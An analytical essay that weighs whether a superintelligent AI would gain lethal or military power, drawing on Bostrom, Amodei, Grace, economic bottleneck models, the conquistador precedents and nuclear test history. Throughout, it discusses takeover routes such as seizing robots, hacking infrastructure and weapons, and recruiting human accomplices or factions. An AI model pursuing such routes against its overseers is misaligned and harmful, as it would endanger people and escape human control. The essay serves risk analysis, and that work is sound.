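# Superintelligence and lethal capability: what lies between advanced reasoning and weapons, robots and military force

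## The claim and the steps from reasoning to lethal force

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea dates back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could help design even better machines. Superintelligence goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Neither term implies that a system has a body, weapons or permission to act, but many accounts of AI catastrophe move quickly from superior intelligence to the ability to defeat everyone.

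That passage contains two inferences. The first is that a system that surpasses every physicist, biologist and engineer would presumably surpass every weapons designer, which is mostly a claim about thinking. The second is that the best weapons designer would be a military power. That also depends on factories, machines, supply lines and armies, and people who accept the first inference often disagree sharply about the second.

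In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with perhaps 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He writes that this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence and control. He considers its lack of a body the best counterargument, and answers that it could take over existing robots or build its own.

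Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to the inference itself. In a passage of their essay *AI as Normal Technology* quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power. The essay includes a diagram of two outlooks, and dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes one of them as the view that more capable models are, more or less inevitably, more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.

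### Three readings of "implies"

"Superintelligence implies military power" could be meant as true by definition, so that anything without military power would not count as superintelligent. It could be a forecast that a superintelligence, once built, would very probably acquire such power. Or it could mean that a superintelligence would acquire it eventually.

One example refutes the claim about words. Suppose a system on a sealed computer receives mathematical conjectures and prints proofs, and would also outperform every expert at any other intellectual task, including weapons engineering, if asked. It has no network connection or tools, and the printer is the only machine it controls. This system is superintelligent but has no way to do even minor physical damage.

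Formal definitions of AGI also separate intelligence from physical ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it across ten equally weighted domains such as reasoning, memory and speed. They deliberately exclude motor skills and touch to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". A system could score 95% on tests of this kind and still lack motor control or the ability to navigate real places, according to *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a paper on evaluating AGI. Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that intelligence needs symbols whose meaning depends on something outside the symbols, but doesn't need a body. If they are right, a system can be fully intelligent without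 a body, and its physical abilities can't be inferred from its intelligence.

Some definitions, though, already contain part of the conclusion. Amodei's later essay relies on the definition of "powerful AI" in his *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which begins with superior intelligence but also includes internet access, the ability to order materials and direct experiments, days or weeks of independent work, and millions of copies running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Anyone who starts from that definition has already assumed much of what the sealed prover lacks.

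The example does not rule out the other two readings. The sealed prover has intelligence without power, but it is an unusual case, because few developers would build such a system only to keep it sealed. They would connect it to other things to make it useful. Ma and Narayanan describe an agent on a server that has to earn a sum of money within a fixed time. It sells code fixes and data processing over the internet, and a cooperative human follows its instructions to transfer money and pass online identity checks, contributing no ideas. This thought experiment assumes free computation and an optimal implementation, so it illustrates a possible route from intelligence to power without showing that the route works. Even the sealed prover can have some influence, since people read its output. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues more generally that text-only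 systems have indirect influence whenever people rely on their recommendations.

So the forecast depends on which tools a system has, who supervises it, how opponents respond, and how much skills such as those on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of AI "superpowers" can accomplish. The long-run claim depends on how much time is allowed. It is the easiest of the three to accept and the least informative, because a military capability that takes fifty years of factory building is a very different danger from one that takes a month.

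### Terms and steps

*Intelligence* is the ability to predict, reason, plan, learn and solve problems. *Actuation* is turning a decision into a physical effect through a robot, a machine, a network-connected device or a person. *Access* is a working means of reaching and using these, such as a login, a network link, a bank account or an employee who follows instructions. *Authority* is the set of decisions that an organisation lets a system make on its behalf. *Deployment* is putting a system to use in a particular organisation with specific tools, access and authority. *Lethal capability* is the practical ability to kill or destroy at a given scale, including the equipment, access and organisation required.

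Access and authority are easy to confuse. A maintenance program has more access than authority if its password lets it reach more than its instructions cover. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system with no authority may still influence the person who has it.

Five steps lie between reasoning and lethal force:

1. Design: working out a weapon that would do what its designer intends.
2. Manufacture: obtaining the materials, equipment and skilled hands, and making the weapon in the quantity needed.
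3. Means of acting: having robots, machines or people to do physical work and to use the weapon.
4. Access to existing systems: gaining control of equipment, networks or weapons that belong to others.
5. Organised force: fielding, supplying and coordinating all this well enough to win against opponents who fight back.

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* gives the example of hypersonic weapons. More intelligence could plausibly help create better ones, but it seems to do less to improve the defence procurement system that would have to buy them. People have had creative ideas for reforming procurement for decades, and the obstacle is political will.

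The list follows the order in which a state would build a force from nothing, but an attacker does not have to follow it. An attacker who seizes existing weapons skips design and manufacture. One who persuades a government to go to war skips almost everything, because the government already has the weapons and the army. A system that gives a design to a human group can leave the group to make the weapon. Making secret manufacture impossible would therefore block one route but leave others open.

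Shortcuts have their own drawbacks. Seizing weapons depends entirely on gaining access to them, which their owners guard, and it yields only weapons that already exist. An argument that the AI could not complete a particular step may be sound for the routes that include that step. Anyone who replies that the AI "would find another way" still has to name that way and examine its obstacles.

### Effective power as a function

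Sienicki and Sienicki offer a compact way to keep these ingredients apart. They write a system's effective power as

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

where *c* is its relevant cognitive capabilities, *a* its autonomy (how far it selects and carries out actions without a person's approval), *r* its access to resources, *d* the authority that people have delegated to it, and *k* its coordination with other systems, people and institutions. The last symbol, *η*, covers the surroundings: the environment, the institutions and the controls in force.

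The same model can have very different values of *P* depending on how it is deployed. In a chat window, it has high *c* and little else. If an operator gives it credentials, a budget and permission to run unattended for a week, *a*, *r* and *d* all rise while *c* stays the same. Limits have the opposite effect. A model with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly, however clever it is.

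The formula is therefore modest. It gives a reason not to infer power directly from a benchmark score, since the score bears on only one of the inputs. But Sienicki and Sienicki specify no form for *F*, no units and no weights, so nobody can use it to calculate a level of danger. They also don't require every factor in every case. They warn against simply multiplying such factors, because the product would be zero whenever any one factor was zero, and the claim that every factor is necessary would have to be argued separately for each route. For instance, a single action can have lasting effects without long operation, and a system without tools can still act through people. They also distinguish effective power from harm, which needs its own explanation of how someone uses the power and why the safeguards fail.

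As written, the formula also describes a single moment, though its inputs may depend on one another over time. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may expand a system's role and that some deployments may allow it to obtain more resources. If high *c* reliably brought higher *r* and *d*, intelligence would lead to power on its own. Whether it would is a central question in the dispute, and an unspecified *F* is compatible with either answer.

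### Bottleneck or substitute

A bottleneck is the step that limits a whole process no matter how much the other steps improve. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) formalize the bottleneck view of intelligence. They divide production into intelligence and "effectors", physical things that change the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. More intelligence can reduce waste by controlling the shovel better, but it adds nothing once the shovel is working at its physical limit.

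Their equation, standard in economics, combines a physical input *P* (no longer the power of the previous formula) and an intelligence input *I* into output *Y*:

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *τ* is the weight on the physical input, and *ρ* determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). When this elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. The inputs are complements when it is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

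Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and intelligence grows while the physical equipment stays the same. Output then depends almost entirely on the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, intelligence × 100 | Output, intelligence × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure bottleneck) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |

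Multiplying intelligence by ten thousand not quite doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5, but multiplies it by more than two thousand if the elasticity is 2. Kording and Marinescu write about wages and economic growth, not weapons, but they trace the disagreement between economists and AI experts to this parameter. Those who expect mild effects can justify them by assuming complements, and those who expect explosive effects can do so by assuming substitutes. The disagreement about weapons likewise depends on which of the two is assumed.

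The bottom row is hard to believe if taken literally. With an elasticity of 2, the equation gives an output of 25 from a hundredfold increase in intelligence and no physical equipment, but intelligence alone can't stop a tank. A more sensible version of the claim is that intelligence finds methods that need less equipment, such as running simulations instead of physical tests, or persuading people instead of building machines.

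Someone can also accept the bottleneck and still expect the superintelligence to win if they think the equipment will grow too. If the physical input grows tenfold while intelligence grows a hundredfold, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises to about 18 times its starting level. Amodei takes this kind of position in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He grants that an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and he lists five things that limit intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, inherent complexity, constraints from humans, and physical law. But he expects these limits to constrain intelligence most at first, and expects intelligence to increasingly work around all of them except physical law. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks even this concedes too much, and doubts that anyone could be confident that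 most of the bottlenecks can't be worked around.

None of these writers measures the elasticity for weapons, but AI research offers a partial comparison. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates in two ways how well cognitive labour can replace computing resources. When those resources are measured as total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes the two inputs clear substitutes. When they are measured as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean a pure bottleneck. If a change of specification can reverse the answer in an industry with usable data, confident claims from either side about the elasticity in weapons production deserve little trust.

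Growth models can suggest how long a physical bottleneck might last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a formula in which physical factors carry 30% of the weight in technological progress. If they do not grow at all, cognitive effort must grow about 43% faster to keep up the same pace, which fast-growing AI could achieve. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) has a much longer delay. In its illustrative calibration, cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Both figures assume that computing grows about 22% a year, and doubling the growth rate in the model would halve them. In such a model the long-run claim is true, but people might still have most of a century to respond.

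### The distance from present systems

Systems in late 2026 are some way from the hypothetical one, and the larger gap seems to be in physical ability. On their test of human-level cognition, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. That result is a year old and the field moves fast, so it is better read as a minimum for current systems. On acting in the world, Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, credit language models with particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, but find that this does not establish unrestricted autonomy or reliable operation of critical infrastructure. The survey *Physical AI*, also from October 2026, treats "physical AGI", competence across varied tasks, environments and bodies without redesign for each task, as the ultimate goal of its field. It leaves open whether today's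 foundations can support more than a growing set of predefined physical tasks, a question that neither a longer list of tasks nor a larger model would settle.

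## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

The best-known general argument that intelligence brings power is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position on Earth to slightly expanded mental faculties, which let people pass on what they learn more efficiently than other animals do. The knowledge accumulated this way has made space flight and hydrogen bombs possible. He reasons that if a small mental advantage led to all that, anything far more intelligent than people could become extremely powerful. The fate of gorillas already depends more on humans than on gorillas, and humanity's fate could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

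### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Bostrom writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore lists six strategically important tasks, and says that a system that sufficiently excels at one of them has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own intelligence |
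| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting human supporters and swaying states or organisations |
| Hacking | Taking over computers, money, infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy hardware, services and influence |

Only technology research bears directly on designing weapons. Bostrom argues that the other skills matter because a system could use one skill to gain the rest. A system good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks, and a good strategist could get human programmers to choose to improve it. On this view, a system's weakness in one area would not protect people for long if it had a skill that led to others. Bostrom also thinks physical equipment is a minor obstacle. He writes that a superintelligence's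 power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and he expects that one pliable human accomplice would probably be enough for the secret stage of a takeover.

However, *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A superintelligence in the ordinary sense outperforms the best individual humans, which is much easier. It could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still design less in a year than the world's millions of engineers do together. Being better than the best person at each task is therefore not enough to give a system all six superpowers, which Bostrom says a full-blown superintelligence would have. Having them also depends on how many copies are running and how fast they think.

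The argument that one skill leads to another is strongest when nobody is resisting. Bostrom says that without competing agents, a system's absolute level of ability hardly matters above some minimum, because the system can plan a way to get whatever it lacks. He thinks even human intelligence is above that minimum if the agent is patient and united. When there are opponents, the system's abilities matter relative to theirs. Military power is power over opponents, so the strongest version of the argument does not apply to war.

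### The chimpanzee analogy

Writers on AI risk often shorten Bostrom's opening argument to the claim that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on a forum for discussing AI and rationality, points out that this is a single example. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than the leopards they live among but don't control them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. The post's author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in an area controls it.

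Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a similar objection in a review of Bostrom's book. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he notes that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, but that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it compared to people as elephants compare to mice.

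David Chapman disputes the historical claim. A commenter under the forum post quotes a passage from his *Better without AI*, which says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman says technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he credits cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. Another commenter says modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, farming about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. By those dates, people with essentially modern brains spent about 94% of their history without farms.

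In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) uses two people to illustrate that power depends on more than a person's own intelligence. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob is an average person in modern America who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, accumulated over generations, and from banks, messaging and trade that let him coordinate with strangers. Grace adds that geniuses alive today live much as other people do.

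Chapman's version goes too far. A participant in the reading group notes that Stone Age humans, unlike chimpanzees, spread across the planet, which suggests a real advantage long before farming. Others in the discussion cite the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who treats cultural learning as the main difference between humans and other apes. Even early modern humans relied on cooking and other food preparation that they had learned from one another. Henrich also collects cases of European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably, because their intelligence did not make up for their lack of local knowledge.

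The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a mental difference between species can lead to an enormous difference in power, but it does not show that raw problem-solving ability is the cause. If the decisive difference was the ability to accumulate knowledge at all, humans already have that ability, and a superintelligence would not cross a comparable threshold by accumulating knowledge better. One forum commenter concludes that speed would then be its only remaining advantage.

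Vinding (2020) also argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that chimpanzees cannot understand human science or politics, whereas humans have concepts from physics and computing with which to understand any future intelligence. These concepts make the gap between humans and such an intelligence less mysterious, but they offer limited protection, just as a beginner who knows every rule of chess still loses to a grandmaster.

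### Knowledge, copies and speed

The obvious reply to Chapman and Grace is that an AI would not start in the Stone Age. Language models already learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they start with the written part of what Bob inherited. They also depend on it. A commenter under the forum post imagines a modern training program in 1950 and suggests that, even with enough computing power, it might have achieved little because there was no internet to train on.

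Grace accepts most of this. She thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating, which would make them stronger competitors than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. Her first reservation is that some knowledge is in habits, customs and equipment, so even a factory's owner may be unable to write down everything that makes it work. Her second is that much of Bob's power depends on what society lets him do, such as owning property, signing contracts and voting. People may refuse to let AI systems do those things, and any wages would probably go to the systems' owners.

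She also argues that people often misjudge scale. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the extraordinarily able mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. By her estimate, someone who expects an AI slightly smarter than a person to outdo a whole weapons programme is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

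Copying could close a gap of that size. In a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage lists duplication, editing, and easily expanded memory and processing among the advantages Bostrom attributes to machines. Training a person takes decades, but once a model is trained, it can run in as many copies as the available computers allow. Amodei's imagined population of 50 million, each working at ten times human speed, would do as much thinking as 500 million people. Grace also recognises that quantity matters, and calls the total amount of AI thinking an empirical question that the standard argument leaves open. She writes that systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. Her objection is therefore strongest for a few systems slightly above human level, the case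 she mainly has in mind, and weakest for a large population of true superintelligences.

Davis and his critics disagree most directly about speed. Davis says that running faster only saves time. If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, replies in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that saving time is itself the danger. Bostrom argues that a millionfold speedup over the brain is physically possible, partly because light travels over a million times faster than nerve signals. At that speed, a community of artificial scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

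The size of this advantage depends on how much faster than humans the AI thinks. At 100 times human speed, the upper end of Amodei's range for the AI he foresees, a day of computing gives about three months of thinking. That is a large advantage, but not as large as coming from a later era of history. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might limit progress more than thinking speed would. If experiments that nobody could speed up took a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast.

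### Cats, emus and incomes

In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a published talk, the programmer and essayist Maciej Ceglowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour in great detail, but he could do nothing if it refused. Ceglowski anticipates the objection that Hawking was disabled, and replies that this makes the comparison fair, because a new AI running on a server would also have to persuade others to help it. He then substitutes Albert Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could grab the cat, but he would then be relying on strength, and the cat might resist him quite well.

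His third example is from 1932, when Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to cull emus that were damaging farms. The birds scattered and avoided open confrontation, and the campaign failed.

These examples refute the idea that the more intelligent party can always get what it wants from the less intelligent one, but they show less about who holds power overall. Many people who can't persuade a cat to enter a carrier still get it in with food, a towel or a second person, and a vet then decides what happens to it. The emus defeated a very small force, which Australia could have enlarged had it cared more. A superintelligence that often failed in single encounters could still have power over people overall, as owners do over their cats. MIRI makes a related point against Davis, who accuses Bostrom of assuming near-omnipotence. It argues that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees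 even though human power is limited in many ways.

Grace offers evidence from differences among people. Those with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only somewhat more intelligent than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Bostrom would answer that differences among humans are too small to be strong evidence. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he regards the gap between an ordinary person and a genius as trivial compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence.

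Grace replies that human ability can vary a great deal, at least in chess. She puts the difference between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, with one point for a win and half for a draw. At *d* = 2,000 that is about one point in 100,000 games. Programs reached amateur level roughly when AI research began in the 1950s, but did not reach world-champion level until 1997.

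A gap in skill that makes a player almost unbeatable at chess seems to bring only a moderately better salary elsewhere. One likely reason is that chess gives both players the same pieces. In most real contests, people start with different allies and different amounts of money and trust, and Grace knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh all of these. She asks why we should expect a hypothetical Charlotte to overtake David if she is more intelligent but starts with less control.

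Suppose Charlotte starts with a millionth of David's resources. If her intelligence lets her resources grow 10% a year relative to his, she catches up after about 145 years. If they double every month relative to his, she catches up in 20 months. If her intelligence gives her a one-time gain but no faster growth, she may never catch up. Anyone arguing that superintelligence wins in the end therefore has to claim that it brings faster growth, and much faster growth if it is to win soon.

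Whether the more intelligent side wins also depends on the rules of the contest. A commenter in the forum discussion notes that AI safety writers like to compare conflict to chess or Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss, although many conflicts are closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who has visibly locked the steering wheel beats any sensible opponent, however clever, because the opponent can only swerve or crash. Cold War strategists used similar reasoning when they argued for automatic retaliation against a nuclear attack. A superintelligence might anticipate the contest and lock its own wheel first, but its advantage would then come from planning ahead, and it would still have reason to fear an opponent who could destroy it.

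### The Spanish conquests as a disputed precedent

Small groups have sometimes overcome much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for forecasting AI progress, described three cases in AI Impacts' 2020 article *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro defeated the Aztec and Inca empires in the early sixteenth century, and around the same time Afonso de Albuquerque took key trading ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was responding to the view that a group can take over the world only if it first has more power than everyone else combined, or grows much faster than everyone else for a while. He thinks modest advantages in technology and strategy were enough in these cases.

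Disease is the obvious competing explanation. Epidemics killed a large part of the native population of the Americas, and one critic of Kokotajlo's account says historians have taken disease seriously as the main cause of the collapse since the 1960s. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success and did not help Europeans conquer Africa or Asia, so it may have contributed in the Americas without being necessary. This is a fair reply about Afonso, but he won a chain of ports, which is much smaller than an empire, and the two American conquests might still have failed without disease.

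Local allies were at least as important. Kokotajlo himself says that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army even while he was fighting the Aztecs. The historian Matthew Restall draws on similar facts in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he argues that allies so outnumbered the Spaniards that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples pursuing their own political aims. A 2004 review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, complains that Restall sometimes attacks straw men and that earlier historians had already debunked many of the myths. Those criticisms concern the book's originality and don't undermine the importance of the allies.

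People who fear an AI takeover can cite the conquistadors' native allies as evidence. An outsider with few soldiers could take control of a divided society by recruiting one side against the other, and soon after his victory Cortés sent largely native armies against neighbouring peoples. People who doubt such a takeover can answer that the soldiers, food and local knowledge all came from existing societies, and that an AI would need human factions willing to fight beside it. Both accounts fit the events, which makes the conquests a better precedent for gaining an army through politics than for building one from nothing.

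The conquests also provide almost no evidence about intelligence, since both sides were human. Kokotajlo credits the victors' better technology and strategy, not greater intelligence, so the cases are relevant to AI only if a superintelligence would first obtain comparable advantages. He also chose three successes, and any estimate of how often small groups win would have to include failed expeditions. He writes that he is not a historian and that the cases do not prove anything about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

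### Lethality without general intelligence

A cause of death can also be catastrophic without being intelligent or planned by anyone, provided that it spreads by itself. Microbes, for example, caused the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

The atomic bomb of 1945 came from human intelligence, with very little help from machines. The physicists at Los Alamos had no electronic computer and used desk calculators, punched-card machines and teams of people who did arithmetic by hand. Far more of the project's labour went into producing the material for the bombs than into designing them. Bostrom gives its peak workforce as about 130,000, the vast majority of them construction workers or plant operators. A thousand copies of von Neumann might have shortened the physicists' work, but they could not have built the plants. The project shows that a state can gain extreme destructive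 power without any artificial intelligence, and that design is only part of the work such a weapon requires.

A more recent example combines narrow software with ordinary hardware. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones use face recognition to find chosen people, and each drone kills its target with a small explosive charge. If such weapons worked as the film depicts, large numbers of cheap drones that could do little more than fly and recognise faces would be enough for mass killing.

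Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, responded to the film that December in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He objected less to the individual drone than to the assumptions that make it a weapon of mass destruction. The scenario depends on governments mass-producing the drones for that purpose, defences against them failing, and terrorists obtaining military stocks and carrying out large coordinated attacks. He found these assumptions questionable at best. Russell and three co-authors defended the scenario in the same magazine the following month.

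Small drones have since killed many soldiers in Ukraine, which makes the individual weapon plausible but does not answer Scharre's objections about supply, defence and coordination. Those objections apply equally to a drone designed by a superintelligence. A better design might make the weapon cheaper or harder to stop, but somebody would still have to produce it in quantity and get it past defenders who adapt.

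A specialised AI system with no understanding of politics could still help its owners kill many people, so a lack of general intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI is safe.

### What analogies can settle

Comparisons like these can refute universal claims. Cats and emus show that the more intelligent side doesn't always prevail, and Cortés shows that a small group can bring down an empire. But these examples don't give a probability, because nobody has a principled way to decide which comparison fits. Grace adds a comparison that points away from catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and achieve things far beyond any individual, yet people have so far kept them more or less under control. Someone who starts from chimpanzees will therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who starts from corporations, even if neither has examined an AI system.

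MIRI and Grace may also be answering different questions. MIRI advises against gambling on large unexpected obstacles, though it says they can't be ruled out. Grace is estimating how likely the risk is, and concludes that it is a reasonable concern but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. A government could accept both views and prepare for a superintelligence that overcomes every obstacle, without expecting one to appear.

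Estimating the chance, or the time available, requires facts about particular routes. For a new weapon, these include how accurately existing theory predicts its behaviour and how many physical tests similar weapons have needed. For a force of drones, they include how many factories could make the parts and how quickly defenders could respond. A million copies of a brilliant engineer might shorten some of these steps from years to days and barely affect others. Comparisons with gorillas or conquistadors can't show which steps would be shortened.

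## Designing a weapon by reasoning, simulation and testing

Designing a weapon means predicting how it will behave before anyone has built it. The designer begins with theory, which gives equations for how materials and energy behave. A computer simulation uses those equations to predict how a particular design will behave, and a test compares the prediction with a real object. A superintelligence would be better than people at theory and simulation, so how long the design took would depend mostly on how much testing remained. Tests also need equipment and space, and other people may notice them.

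### What calculation can replace

Some engineers need almost no full-scale tests. Structural engineers don't build trial skyscrapers, because others have already measured the strength of steel and concrete, and the formulas they use have been confirmed by thousands of standing buildings. A new tower may have an unusual shape, but its physics stays within the range that engineers have already checked.

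Calculation is much less reliable outside that range. There may be no data on how a new alloy ages over twenty years. Two components that work separately may fail when combined because heat from one softens the glue in the other, and a model that omits the glue will not predict this. Some systems are also chaotic, so tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is worthless.

In principle, a very intelligent system could derive missing properties from basic physics, since quantum mechanics governs how materials behave. The difficulty is the size of the calculation. A full description of 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Quantum computers may ease this problem for some materials, but physicists mostly rely on approximations, and they need measurements to learn which one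 works for each material. A superintelligence could invent better approximations, but it would still need measurements to learn whether they held for a material unlike any that people had studied.

### The nuclear test record

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Since then, its laboratories have maintained the arsenal without nuclear explosions, using simulations, non-nuclear experiments and inspections of ageing weapons. The simulations still depend on the old tests, because the laboratories adjust them until they reproduce those tests' results. They are therefore most trustworthy for designs close to those the country has already exploded.

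Even excellent physicists have made large errors when predicting results farther from past data. In 1954, the designers of the American Castle Bravo test expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT. It was about 15 million. Their estimate was too low because they had assumed that one component of the fuel would contribute almost nothing. More careful thinking might have led them to question the assumption, but a measurement would have shown whether it was true.

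But a crude first weapon requires far fewer than 1,054 tests. Many of those tests were for making weapons smaller or safer, or for studying their effects. North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017. The designers of the Hiroshima bomb never tested it at full scale, because they trusted its relatively simple mechanism and had measured the important properties of its material in the laboratory. They did test their more complicated design before it was used.

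Fusion research offers a more recent comparison. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at tiny fuel capsules, opened in 2009, and simulations led its scientists to expect ignition by 2012. They first achieved it in December 2022, after years of experiments that fell short of the predictions. Data from those experiments made the forecast useful. Before the successful shot, a model that combined the data with simulations put the chance of ignition at 74%, as Brian Spears and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025.

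### Thinking without experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he argues that no system could read everything about past nuclear experiments and then produce working fusion in a day. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

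The remark about colliders is too strong, because people often miss what their existing data imply. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. A better thinker might have had the idea much sooner, although somebody would still have had to try it in a laboratory.

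At the opposite extreme, Yudkowsky suggests in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might not yet prefer that theory to Newton's. The qualification matters because a weapons designer has to know which candidate theory is right before relying on one.

Kelly also argues that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out, and that somebody must check in real time whether the omission matters. He says a complete simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. This is a good objection to simulating everything, but designers rarely need to do that. Astronomers can calculate centuries of planetary motion in seconds because they can ignore nearly everything about the planets except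 their masses, positions and speeds. It is harder to know what to ignore in a system that nobody has studied.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, makes a similar case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI), a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee finds this hard to reconcile with the book's early chapters, which argue that people cannot predict what evolution or AI training will produce, no matter how clever they are. He argues that if some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, a superintelligence would also have to run slow experiments on them.

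The book's two positions contradict each other less than Lee suggests. Dog breeders can't predict where evolution would take wolves, but they can produce a dog with short legs. Similarly, a designer can choose parts that behave predictably. But breeders succeed through many generations of trial and error, which supports Lee's point about experiments. The claim about a week is a wild guess, and it needs evidence that biology is predictable enough to skip most of that work.

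In a discussion of an earlier article at Understanding AI, one reader imagines a million AI systems designing a rocket at 100 times human speed. They would finish the drawings quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test the rocket. A supplier might also give inaccurate specifications for a part, which would make the real rocket differ from the simulated one. Another reader replies that an AI could learn from past tests and inspect the part itself. On this view, a destructive system could still depend on testing, as long as it needed few enough tests to stay ahead of people.

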